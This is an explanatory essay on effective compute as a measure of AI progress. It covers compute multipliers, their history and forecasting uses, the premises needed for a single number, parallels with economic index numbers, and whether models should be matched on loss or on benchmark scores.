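# Effective compute as a single measure of AI progress

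## What effective compute means and who uses it

Effective compute measures the size of an AI training run by the amount of computation an older training method would have needed to produce an equally good model. A company with better algorithms or data than its predecessors therefore has more effective compute than the computation it actually used. Forecasters use effective compute to estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, and at least one AI developer, Anthropic, has included it in its rules for when a new model needs full safety testing.

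Effective compute is measured in FLOP. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^24 FLOP is a million billion billion operations.

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. During pretraining, the long first stage, software feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next piece with the actual one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The average error is called the loss. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to a good score. Running the finished model is called inference, which takes further compute each time someone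 asks it a question.

Buyers care about what a model can do rather than its loss. Developers test a model's abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. The problems might be mathematics questions, programming tasks or photographs to label.

More training compute tends to give better models, and the trend is smooth enough that researchers can fit a formula to it. This formula, called a scaling law, relates loss or some other score to compute, model size and the amount of data. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei gives an invented example in which each tenfold increase in training cost raises the share of coding tasks a model solves by 20 percentage points. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of the tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

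### Two curves and the gap between them

In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho draws a graph of capability against training compute, with each equal step along the compute axis meaning ten times more. The essay appeared in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Increasingly large models trained with the same recipe form a rising line on the graph. The recipe here means everything about training apart from the amount of compute, including the network's architecture, the optimiser and its settings, the data and the training stages. A better recipe produces a new line to the left of the old one, because each level of capability now takes less compute.

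The horizontal gap between the lines is the compute multiplier: how many times more compute the older recipe, called the baseline recipe, needs in order to match the newer one. Some papers call it the compute-equivalent gain. The definition of effective compute follows directly:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{compute multiplier} \times \text{training compute}$$

Suppose the baseline recipe needs 5 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain score, and a new recipe reaches the same score with 10^24. The multiplier is 5. If a company then trains a model using the new recipe and three times the baseline run's compute, or 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, its effective compute is 5 times that, or 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 15 times the baseline run. This figure is a claim about how much compute the baseline recipe would have needed to match the new model, even if nobody has trained it at that scale.

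In symbols, write $f_{\text{old}}(C)$ for the capability that the baseline recipe reaches with $C$ FLOP, and $f_{\text{new}}(C)$ for the new recipe. The multiplier is the number $m$ for which

$$f_{\text{new}}(C) = f_{\text{old}}(mC).$$

In that equation, $m$ can vary with $C$. It is constant only if the two lines are parallel. The worked example relied on this unstated assumption when it applied a multiplier measured at 10^24 FLOP to a run fifteen times larger. Ho acknowledges the simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) lists, among the things the field still lacks, a clear account of whether efficiency gains persist across scales of compute.

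An effective compute figure also means nothing without its baseline, so *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on using compute figures in AI regulation, calls effective compute a relative metric. Similarly, a price in "adjusted dollars" is uninformative until someone names the year, as in "1990 dollars." OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, also compared compute to money in 2020, when it suggested thinking of compute in 2012 and 2019 as different currencies because the same amount could accomplish more in 2019.

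Usage varies on what the multiplier includes. Older papers use the term "algorithmic progress", but a recipe includes its training data, and Ho prefers "software progress" because he thinks better data may account for most of the gain. Efficiency can also refer to the compute needed to run a model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) defines algorithmic efficiency to cover both training and inference but, like most work on effective compute, considers only training.

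The direct way to find the multiplier is to train models with both recipes until their performance matches. This is expensive, so researchers often use published results instead. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes a procedure for improvements added after the main training. The researcher looks for a case in which a smaller model with the improvement outperforms a larger model without it, preferably with the same architecture and training method, and compares their training compute. If the larger model used ten times the compute, the improvement was worth at least a factor of ten on that benchmark. Researchers can also fit a scaling law to the old recipe and extend it until it reaches the new model's performance. This gives an estimate even when the old recipe would be too expensive to scale up, but it assumes the formula holds well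 beyond the data.

### How the idea spread

Researchers compared software gains with hardware gains before deep learning became dominant. Katja Grace's 2013 survey of chess, Go, physics simulation and several kinds of optimisation problem concluded that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. Hernandez and Brown, at OpenAI, cite that survey as a forerunner of their 2020 paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They found that the training compute needed to match the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current interest in neural networks, had fallen 44-fold by 2019.

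Hernandez and Brown then estimated the growth in effective compute, in a section of the paper they call more speculative than the rest. Earlier work at OpenAI had found that the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Over the same years, the AlexNet measurements showed a 25-fold efficiency gain. Since researchers had more compute and each unit of it did more, Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two figures and got a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute.

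They defined the product as a comparison between the cost of training the models of 2018 and the cost of "scaling up" the models of 2012 to the same capability. Scaling up allows more compute, parameters and data, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that." They had first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge amount of compute, but dropped the idea because nobody could observe that.

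The weakness of this estimate is that it applies a multiplier from one task to compute spent on others. The figure of 25 comes from labelling photographs, while the 300,000 comes from the largest training runs of the period, and by 2020 systems of that size were playing games and processing language. Hernandez and Brown reasonably thought 25 was probably too low for those systems, partly because they had measured bigger gains in machine translation.

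Epoch AI took up the measurement. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) objected that a single, rather low performance threshold tends to understate progress, and replaced it with a statistical model in which accuracy depends on both training compute and the calendar year. The model yields an exchange rate between time and compute. If a year of new ideas raises accuracy as much as quadrupling the compute would, then effective compute is doubling every six months. In the paper's notation, with $\alpha_{\text{Year}}$ for the effect of a year and $\alpha_{\text{compute}}$ for the effect of compute on a logarithmic scale, the doubling time in years is

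$$\log(2) \times \frac{\alpha_{\text{compute}}}{\alpha_{\text{Year}}}.$$

The estimate was about nine months, compared with Hernandez and Brown's sixteen. In 2024, Ho and others extended the approach to language models.

Forecasters have also used effective compute. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated the compute needed for human-level AI by comparison with the human brain, and converted expected algorithmic progress into an equivalent amount of training compute. Tom Davidson's 2023 report on AI takeoff speeds, for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built an economic model around effective compute. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* projects algorithmic progress, investment and hardware efficiency to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also uses effective compute, but bases the requirement for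 advanced AI on benchmark trends instead of the brain.

AI companies use this vocabulary routinely. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes that every leading developer regularly discovers compute multipliers, often of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2, and occasionally of about 10. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), since superseded, made a fourfold rise in effective compute one trigger for comprehensive testing of a model. Writers on regulation became interested because, when the same performance takes less compute each year, a legal threshold in raw FLOP gradually stops picking out the models it was meant for.

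### Why people wanted one number

Effective compute is attractive partly because benchmark scores are hard to reason with. Hernandez and Brown point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of about five points, and that other tasks are scored in quite different units. A factor of two in compute means twice the operations whatever the task, so restating progress as a reduction in compute at least puts everything in the same units.

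Effective compute also separates progress into what a developer spent and what it knew. The argument over DeepSeek shows why this distinction is useful. In late 2024, the Chinese company released V3, a model that came near the leading American ones on some tasks, and reported a training cost of about $6 million. Many people took it for a breakthrough. Amodei replied that he guessed the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, and he put V3 about a factor of two behind the American models on the scaling curve. Multiplying the two gives eight, so a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier, even without a breakthrough.

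Both inputs to this argument are guesses by the head of a competing company. If costs were falling only twofold a year, the expected discount would be fourfold and V3 would look more remarkable. But the framework lets people identify exactly which number they disagree about.

For forecasting, the great convenience is that the parts multiply. Davidson writes the effective compute of the largest training run as

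$$\text{software} \times \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\$} \times \$,$$

that is, the quality of the training methods, times the computation a dollar buys, times the dollars spent. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add (strictly, the growth rates of their logarithms). A forecaster who expects budgets to level off can shrink that one term and leave the others alone.

Davidson does much the same in the simplest version of his model. He estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily perform 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could perform all of them. His best guess is that the more capable AI needs 10,000 times more effective compute, or four tenfold increases. Effective compute grows by about 0.7 tenfold increases per year at first, then by about 0.4 once the largest training run can no longer use a growing share of the world's AI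 chips. At an average of 0.5 per year, the transition takes eight years. When he lets AI speed up research and the economy during the transition, and allows for uncertainty in the inputs, the median drops to about three years.

The eight years come from dividing a gap of four tenfold steps by half a step a year, which makes sense only if better chips, bigger budgets and cleverer methods all advance AI on a single scale. Davidson explicitly assumes this, supposing that some amount of compute would have been enough to train human-level AI with the methods of 2020 and that algorithmic progress only reduces that amount. He also gives a range of one to eight tenfold steps for the gap, so eight years is a rough estimate even if the assumption holds.

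There are reasons to doubt that a single number can capture AI progress. In an earlier essay, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), Ho asked what "level of performance" means in the standard definition, since the answer seems to depend on the benchmark. Amodei calls the numbers on his own scaling curve a crude average because models have different strengths. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page gives a recent example. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score estimated from many benchmarks. It set a record on the mathematics version of the index but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version.

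Expressing the difference between those two models as a ratio of compute would give a figure above one for mathematics and below one for programming. Comparing an old recipe with a new one can cause the same problem. If the old recipe needs five times the compute to match the new one in mathematics and fifty times in programming, the definition gives two multipliers, and somebody has to pick one or average them. It is unclear whether the resulting number can still separate the effect of spending from that of know-how, multiply cleanly and be extrapolated into the future.

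## What must be true for one number to suffice

Suppose a new recipe has a compute multiplier of 10 on coding and 2 on questions that test recall of facts. Lab A trains a model with the old recipe and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Lab B uses the new recipe but only 10^24 FLOP. On coding, lab B's effective compute is 10^25 FLOP, twice lab A's. On recall, it is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of lab A's. Lab B's model is therefore better at coding but worse at recall.

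No single effective compute figure for lab B fits both results. Any figure above 5 × 10^24 wrongly puts lab B ahead on recall, and any figure below it wrongly puts lab B behind on coding. Averaging the two multipliers does not help much, because the answer depends on the kind of average. The ordinary mean of 10 and 2 is 6, which puts lab B ahead, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 4.5, which puts lab B behind.

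### Six premises

The example breaks only one assumption, that a multiplier is the same for every task. A single number depends on five others as well.

1. A better recipe shifts the curve by the same factor at every scale. Only then can a lab measure a multiplier in a cheap experiment and apply it to an expensive run. Suppose the reducible part of the loss falls in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$ under the old recipe and $C^{-0.06}$ under the new one. The multiplier then grows in proportion to $C^{0.06/0.05-1} = C^{0.2}$, or about 1.6 times for every tenfold increase in compute. If it is 10 at 10^24 FLOP, it is only 1.6 at 10^20, and a lab that tested the recipe there would badly underrate it. Real gains can behave like this: in a comparison that Ho cites in his essay for Epoch AI, one architecture's advantage over an older one rose from 6.3 to 26 as compute grew thirtyfold. When this premise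 fails, the split between spending and know-how fails too, since part of the software gain only arrives when somebody buys more chips.

2. The factor is the same for every task. Otherwise the index can put two models in the wrong order, as it did with the two labs. The apparent speed of progress also depends on what people choose to track. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* contrasts the error in predicting text, which fell fairly steadily over the years, with context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Context length grew slowly until about 2022 and then shot up after the introduction of FlashAttention, a faster way of carrying out one of the main calculations in a language model.

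3. The choice of baseline does not matter. A researcher can ask how much more compute the old recipe needs to match the new model, or how much less the new recipe needs to match the old one. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that people often conflate these questions even though the answers may differ. They do differ with the exponents above. The new recipe at 10^24 FLOP matches the old one at 10^25, a multiplier of 10. But to match the old recipe at 10^24, the new one needs about 1.5 × 10^23, a saving of only 6.8 times. As long as a single score measures capability, changing the baseline cannot reverse the order of two models, because a higher score always corresponds to more baseline compute. What changes is the ratio between them. A fourfold trigger for safety tests, like the one Anthropic used, depends on exactly that ratio, so a company could cross the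 line with one baseline and stay under it with another.

4. Separate gains multiply. If better data is worth a factor of 3 and a better optimiser a factor of 2, the two together should be worth 6. This does not follow from parallel curves. Each improvement might shift the curve by a constant factor on its own, yet two of them might fix the same weakness and be worth little more together than apart. Other pairs might only work in combination. The error builds up quickly over a long list of small improvements. Ten gains of 1.2 multiply to 6.2, but if each is worth only 1.1 once the others are in place, the total is 2.6.

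5. The old recipe could reach the new level with enough compute. Many scaling laws include a floor, a loss that the recipe cannot get below however much compute it uses, and a developer that runs out of fresh text may stop improving well before that. If the old recipe stops short of the new model's performance, no multiplier exists. A researcher who extends a fitted curve without the floor will still get a number, and probably a very large one. Anyone who takes that number literally will conclude that enough chips could have bought the new ability years earlier, which is false.

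6. The compute used at run time is held fixed. Some models do better when they write out long working before they answer, so capability depends on inference compute as well as training compute. Suppose testers give the new model a hundred times more inference compute per question than the old one. Part of its higher score comes from that extra spending, but the definition attributes all of it to the training recipe. The multiplier then depends on how long the testers let each model run, and two models may even swap places when the allowance changes.

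Some of these failures are more serious than others. If only the first or third premise fails, effective compute still ranks models correctly on a given score, and only statements about ratios, such as "four times more", are unreliable. If the second or sixth fails, the ranking may be wrong. If the fifth fails, there may be no correct figure.

### The same problem in economics

Economists met most of these difficulties long before anyone trained a language model. They describe an industry with a production function, a formula that gives output from inputs such as capital and labour. Better technology can change that function in almost any way, which makes it hard to say anything definite about technical progress. Solow (1967), in *Some Recent Developments in the Theory of Production*, discusses a restricted form that economists had found more helpful:

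$$Q = F[a(T)X,\; b(T)Y].$$

Here $Q$ is output, $X$ and $Y$ are the inputs, and $T$ is the state of technology. If $a$ rises by 5% and $b$ by 10%, one unit of $X$ does what 1.05 units did before, and one unit of $Y$ does what 1.10 units did. Economists call technical change factor-augmenting when it has the same effect as having more of the inputs. Effective compute applies this idea to training, with the compute multiplier in place of $a$.

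Solow calls this form "a genuine specialization". For example, it cannot represent changes in the exponents of a Cobb-Douglas function, the standard formula in which output depends on each input raised to a fixed power. The shift from 0.05 to 0.06 in the first premise is a similar change. Solow accepts the loss of generality because the restricted form gives researchers something definite to estimate. The same argument reasonably justifies using effective compute as a simplification, but it does not show that the simplification is true.

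Solow also lets each input have its own multiplier, since a single neutral one seemed too restrictive to fit the facts. For AI, the natural counterpart would be one multiplier for training compute and another for inference compute. That would relax the sixth premise, but it would also replace the single number with two. The multipliers would not necessarily show where an improvement came from, because, as Solow warns, an improvement highly specific to one input may show up in the other's multiplier, or in both.

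A related question is when economists can add different kinds of machine into a single quantity called capital. Fisher (1981), in *On the Simultaneous Existence of Full and Partial Capital Aggregates*, restates a theorem from his earlier work. The theorem covers firms that each own one kind of capital, draw on a common supply of labour, and have constant returns to scale, so that doubling every input doubles output. For these firms, a capital total exists only if all the technical differences between them are capital-augmenting, meaning that one unit of any kind of machine is equivalent in production to a fixed number of units of any other kind.

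For effective compute, this would mean that one FLOP under the new recipe is always worth the same number of FLOP under the old one. In the two-lab example, it is worth ten for coding but only two for recall. The theorem does not strictly apply to AI training, whose returns are far from constant and which does not involve firms sharing workers. But it shows how demanding the fixed exchange rate is even in a simplified model, and Fisher calls the conditions for such totals quite restrictive.

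### Choosing the weights

When there is no fixed exchange rate, somebody has to choose weights. Frisch (1936), in *Annual Survey of General Economic Theory*, says the index-number problem arises when people want a single quantity for a collection of measurements with no common physical unit. For prices, he finds the amount of money in one situation that leaves a person just as well off as some amount in another, and uses the ratio of the two as the price index. Replacing "just as well off" with "just as capable" and money with training compute gives the definition of a compute multiplier.

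Frisch saw that the ratio might depend on the standard of living used for the comparison. If the price of bread doubles and the price of theatre tickets stays the same, the cost of living rises more for poor families than for rich ones. He called the special case in which the same ratio applies to everyone "expenditure proportionality". This case corresponds to the first premise, with small and large budgets in place of small and large training runs.

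An exact index exists in some circumstances. In *Unification Theorem for the Two Basic Dualities of Homothetic Demand Theory*, Samuelson (1972) finds that there is an "unequivocal measure of real output" when people divide their spending in the same proportions at every level of income. He did not think this condition realistic, and two years later he and Subramanian Swamy called it "the Santa Claus hypothesis". Hillinger (2002) opens *A General Theory of Price and Quantity Aggregation and Welfare Measurement* with the passage containing that phrase. He agrees that the condition is unrealistic, but argues that a suitably weighted average can still serve as a measure without it.

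The choice of weights can greatly change measured growth. *Soviet Performance from the Gerschenkron Perspective* reproduces the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron's figures for American machinery output between 1899 and 1939. With 1899 output set at 100, the same 1939 output is 1,542 at 1899 prices (growth of 7.1% a year) and 198 at 1939 prices (1.7% a year). The usual explanation is that the machines whose output grew fastest also became relatively cheap, so they count for much more at the old prices. AI benchmarks have no market prices, but their tasks can similarly be weighted by their importance when the old model came out or by their importance now.

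Averaging across tasks avoids the choice only if each task's multiplier is a noisy reading of one true multiplier. Some economists once made a similar assumption about prices: a change in the general price level would ideally move every price in proportion, and any departure from proportion was an error of observation. Frisch agreed with John Maynard Keynes that this was "root-and-branch erroneous", because there was no reason to expect prices to move in proportion.

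The objection applies only partly to AI. Benchmark scores are noisy, for example when question sets are small, so some of the spread between multipliers is probably error. But if the new recipe trains on far more code, multipliers of 10 on coding and 2 on recall reflect a real difference in how much the recipe improves each skill, which an average would hide.

### Exact, useful or misleading

Effective compute is exact if all six premises hold. It then gives the order of any two models and the ratio between them on every task, and nobody has to choose weights.

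A single number can still be a useful average when some of the premises fail. Caves, Christensen and Diewert (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Index Numbers*, study productivity comparisons in which technical change favours some inputs or products over others. They show that, for a flexible family of production functions, a standard productivity index corrected for scale equals the mean of two comparisons. Broadly, one uses the first technology as its reference and the other uses the second. If the third premise fails, the equivalent would be to report both the 10 and the 6.8 and take their geometric mean, about 8.2. That is a sensible summary, provided that readers don't mistake it for the compute the old recipe would need.

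When two situations are similar, the exact formula used to compare them generally matters little. An International Monetary Fund chapter on index numbers says that three of the best-regarded formulas give nearly the same result when prices and quantities are nearly the same in both situations. Effective compute is often used to compare situations that differ much more, such as by several years of new recipes or a thousandfold rise in compute, and the chapter's finding does not cover differences that large.

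An average starts to mislead when the order of the two labs depends on the task. Lab B used 10^24 FLOP. If lab A had used less than 2 × 10^24, lab B would be ahead on both tasks, and if lab A had used more than 10^25, lab A would be ahead on both. In either case, any average of 2 and 10 would give the right order. Between those limits, each lab is ahead on one task, and an average hides this. Lab A actually used 5 × 10^24, so with a weighted geometric mean, lab B comes out ahead if coding gets more than about 57% of the weight. A customer who only wants a programming assistant can reasonably give coding nearly all of it. Frisch makes the general point that arguments about the most correct weights are bound to be vague until someone has defined what the index is for.

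A rough test is to compare the gap between two models with the spread between the multipliers. A fivefold spread hardly matters if one model is a thousand times ahead. But the spread can also grow over time, so comparisons over longer periods are not always safer. If three successive recipes each bring a tenfold gain on coding and a twofold gain on recall, and the gains multiply, the totals are 1,000 and 8, and the spread has grown from 5 to 125. If one recipe favours coding and the next favours recall, much of the spread cancels out.

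## Matching models on loss or on tasks

To measure a compute multiplier, a researcher has to decide what makes two models equally good. The multiplier is loss-matched if the models have equal loss on the same text, and task-matched if they have equal scores on a benchmark or set of benchmarks. Lab B's figures of 10 for coding and 2 for recall were both task-matched.

A loss-matched multiplier measures progress at predicting text, while a task-matched multiplier measures progress at solving problems. Suppose a developer replaces some of the Wikipedia articles in its training data with worked mathematics examples. The new model might predict Wikipedia text slightly worse than before but solve many more mathematics problems. Its multiplier would be below 1 on Wikipedia loss and well above 1 on a mathematics benchmark, and both figures would be correct.

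One reason to match models on loss is that scores on single tasks are often erratic. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. Loss falls much more smoothly, and researchers can measure it even for small models that fail every question on a hard benchmark.

### Equal loss

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability is always 1 in 20, the loss is $\log 20$, or about 3.0. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, or 20 in this example.

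The best-known loss-matched estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They start from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. $E$ is the floor that no amount of either can get below, and the other letters are constants to be fitted. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues then replace $N$ and $D$ with "effective" versions that grow with the year of publication, $Y$:

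$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N (Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D (Y - Y_0)}$$

If $g_D$ is positive, a model from 2020, for example, needs less text than a model from 2015 to reach the same performance. Training compute is roughly $6ND$, so better recipes alone make effective compute grow at the rate $g_N + g_D$ and double every $\log 2 / (g_N + g_D)$ years.

The published coefficients imply that $g_N$ is about 0.06 and $g_D$ about 0.90. Their sum, 0.96, gives a doubling time of 0.72 years, or just under nine months. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to many random resamples of the data, the median was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3. At the median rate, an old recipe needed about 2.7 times as much compute to match a new one for each year between them. The separate values of $g_N$ and $g_D$ are much less informative than their sum,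 because in the resampled fits one tended to go up when the other went down. We therefore can't tell from the data whether recipes improved by using parameters better or by using text better.

The data covered 2012 to 2023. The researchers collected more than 400 models with results on WikiText-103 or WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, or on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. About 231 came with enough information to use. The researchers tried around 90 variants of the formula and chose among them by how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. The variant they chose has no floor, because they could not estimate one reliably from the data. It therefore assumes that any recipe can reach any loss with enough compute, which is the fifth of the six premises. Adding a floor barely changed the doubling time.

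Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues extrapolate the trend from 2014 to 2023 to get the paper's most quoted figure, an improvement equivalent to about 22,000 times more compute. Over the same period, the physical compute in large training runs grew about a millionfold, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. They call the extrapolation naive and point out that no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. The total is also very sensitive to the rate. Doubling every 8.4 months for exactly nine years gives about 7,400, a third as much.

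These figures describe pretraining only up to 2023 and leave out fine-tuning and other improvements made after pretraining. They also depend on which models researchers chose to publish and test, so their error bars are wide.

### Equal scores

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years. Early models score near zero on a hard benchmark, and once models score near 100% the benchmark saturates, meaning that it can no longer tell good models from better ones. A 2019 model and a 2025 model may have no informative benchmark in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by linking many benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. They assume that each model has one capability number, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

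$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\text{slope} \times (\text{capability} - \text{difficulty})\big)$$

The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On the paper's scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high-effort setting has 2.65. For an invented benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, the formula predicts scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

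A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and dropped any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Stretching or shifting the whole scale would fit the scores equally well, so they fixed it by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense reading test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index in the same way, but keeps updating the data and puts the scores on a different scale.

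The fit uses no information about compute or dates. Those come in at a second stage, where Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that

$$\text{capability} = k \log(\text{training compute}) + b.$$

The slope $k$ is how much capability a model gains from more compute under a fixed recipe, and $b$ is the quality of the recipe. Suppose $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year. To match the new recipe, the old one must make up $\Delta b$ through compute alone, so it has to raise the logarithm of its compute by $\Delta b / k$. The yearly multiplier is therefore

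$$\exp\left(\frac{\Delta b}{k}\right).$$

Rescaling the capability index multiplies $\Delta b$ and $k$ by the same factor, so this ratio does not depend on the index's arbitrary units.

To find $k$, the researchers needed models that share a recipe but differ in compute, so they used families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. They then applied each family's $k$ to the leading models from all companies to see how fast $b$ was rising. The original LLaMA family gives $k = 0.18$ and $\Delta b = 0.30$ a year, so the multiplier is $\exp(0.30/0.18) \approx 5$. Llama 2 gives $k = 0.20$ and $\Delta b = 0.26$ a year, so the multiplier is $\exp(0.26/0.20) \approx 4$.

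Llama 3.1 gives a very different answer. Its $k$ is only 0.12, with $\Delta b$ at 0.40, and the paper reports a multiplier of about 20. (The rounded inputs give 28, because the exponential is sensitive to small changes in them.) A low $k$ raises the estimate in two ways. Less of the rise in capability is attributed to compute, which leaves more for $b$, and $\Delta b is divided by $k$, so each unit of $b$ counts as more compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Averaging the three values of $k$ gives their central estimate of about 6 a year, within a range of 1 to 50.

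A yearly gain of 6 is more than double the loss-matched estimate of 2.7. But the two studies cover different years, and the benchmark scores also reflect the effects of each model's post-training, so the gap cannot be attributed to the matching method alone.

### Comparing like with like

A model's loss per token depends on how its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits the text. Suppose one model's tokenizer divides a passage of 1,000 bytes into 250 tokens, and the model's loss is 2.0 per token. Another model's tokenizer divides the same passage into 200 longer tokens, and its loss is 2.4 per token. The second model predicts the passage better despite its higher loss per token, because its total loss is 480, against 500 for the first. Dividing total loss by the length of the text in bytes makes the two models comparable. Converted to the usual unit, bits per byte, their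 losses are about 0.72 and 0.69.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used published losses per token, so differences in vocabulary size, the number of different tokens a model can use, could have distorted their estimate. When they added a term for vocabulary size, the estimated doubling time fell from 8.4 months to 8.0. Context length may matter more, because models that can use more of the preceding text predict the next token better. The researchers roughly calculate that longer contexts lowered loss each year by 10 to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did.

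No similar fix makes losses on different texts comparable. Some text is more predictable, so a loss of 2 on computer code and a loss of 2 on poetry do not show equal skill. Researchers therefore have to use the same text for every model, and their choice of text implicitly determines how much each kind of improvement counts. A multiplier measured on Wikipedia, for example, reflects better programming data only to the extent that the data also improves the prediction of encyclopaedia articles.

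Near the top of a benchmark's scale, a small rise in score implies a large rise in compute. On the same invented benchmark, with a slope of 3 and the average Llama $k$ of 0.168, a rise from 50% to 52% corresponds to 1.17 times as much compute, while a rise from 97% to 99% corresponds to about 9 times as much. A few errors in the answer key could easily produce or prevent the second rise. Combining benchmarks helps because harder ones take over as easy ones saturate. But nearly every model scores close to zero on the newest benchmarks, so their difficulty is uncertain, and Ho, Denain and colleagues think the method they use probably overestimates it.

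Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, or publish only their flattering results. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for signs of this by estimating capabilities separately from 9 benchmarks on which a major developer had reported a score and 10 on which none had. On average, models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is about two months' progress, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large. The result is mildly reassuring, though reporting a score is a weak sign that a developer trained for that benchmark. The gap is also more significant in terms of compute, since with $k$ at 0.168, 0.12 units is a factor of two.

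The scores also reflect factors other than training. Many came from outside groups that used different scaffolds (the software around a model that gives it tools or a procedure), and some models used far more compute per answer than others. The index has no separate term for either factor.

### Equal loss with unequal skill

If equal loss always meant equal skill, the choice between the two kinds of match would hardly matter. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, give the best evidence that this is sometimes nearly true. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different points in training, and compared each one's loss on general text with its loss on test questions. For the test loss, they measured how much probability the model gave to the correct answer. The relationship followed a curve of this form:

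$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

The researchers then changed one part of the recipe at a time. Changing the model size, context length or optimiser settings had little or no effect on the curve. The same was true of replacing Llama's transformer architecture with Mamba, which handles earlier text quite differently. Changing the tokenizer had a minor effect. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve a lot, and even removing duplicates from one data set shifted it slightly.

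Suppose a new architecture matches the old one's text loss with a fifth of the compute, and both use the same data. If both models follow the same curve relating text loss to loss on the test questions, they also have equal loss on those questions, so the multiplier is 5 there too. The same is true of every other test for which they share a curve. A multiplier from better data may not carry over to the tests, because the old and new models are on different curves. *Small-Scale Experiments* calls the shared-curve case the "perplexity-capability correspondence", also on the condition that the pretraining data stay fixed.

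*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) adds some favourable evidence. It compares several strategies for expanding a training set, at several model sizes. Accuracy on five easier benchmarks falls on a single curve when plotted against loss on held-out text, whatever the strategy or model size, and so does the probability of correct answers on harder benchmarks. Changing how a developer prepares the data therefore does not always change the relationship between loss and task performance.

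However, a model's test loss does not always reflect how often it answers correctly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that Mamba never beat random guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, yet its test loss followed the curve just as well. Their own models were small, at just over 400 million parameters, though they added some larger public ones.

Models from different developers, which rarely share data, behave as these results suggest they would. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) found that openly available models with the same loss got different scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The paper attributes this to ordinary loss giving every token equal importance. A model may predict all the routine words in a worked solution well and still get the one number that matters wrong.

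Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) report the most extreme separation of loss and skill in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They generated artificial text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196 for one data set. They trained models until their loss was very close to that limit, then tested what each had learned by training a simple classifier to identify features of the underlying grammar from the model's internal numbers.

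A normally trained model with a loss of 3.204 identified one feature correctly 89.9% of the time. Another model of the same size, trained with an extra objective designed to make it worse at such tests, had almost the same loss, 3.206, but an accuracy of 83.1%. A lookup table whose internal numbers are the correct probabilities has the best possible loss, but would score only 71.2%. Larger models also beat smaller ones with nearly the same loss, by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on the three artificial data sets.

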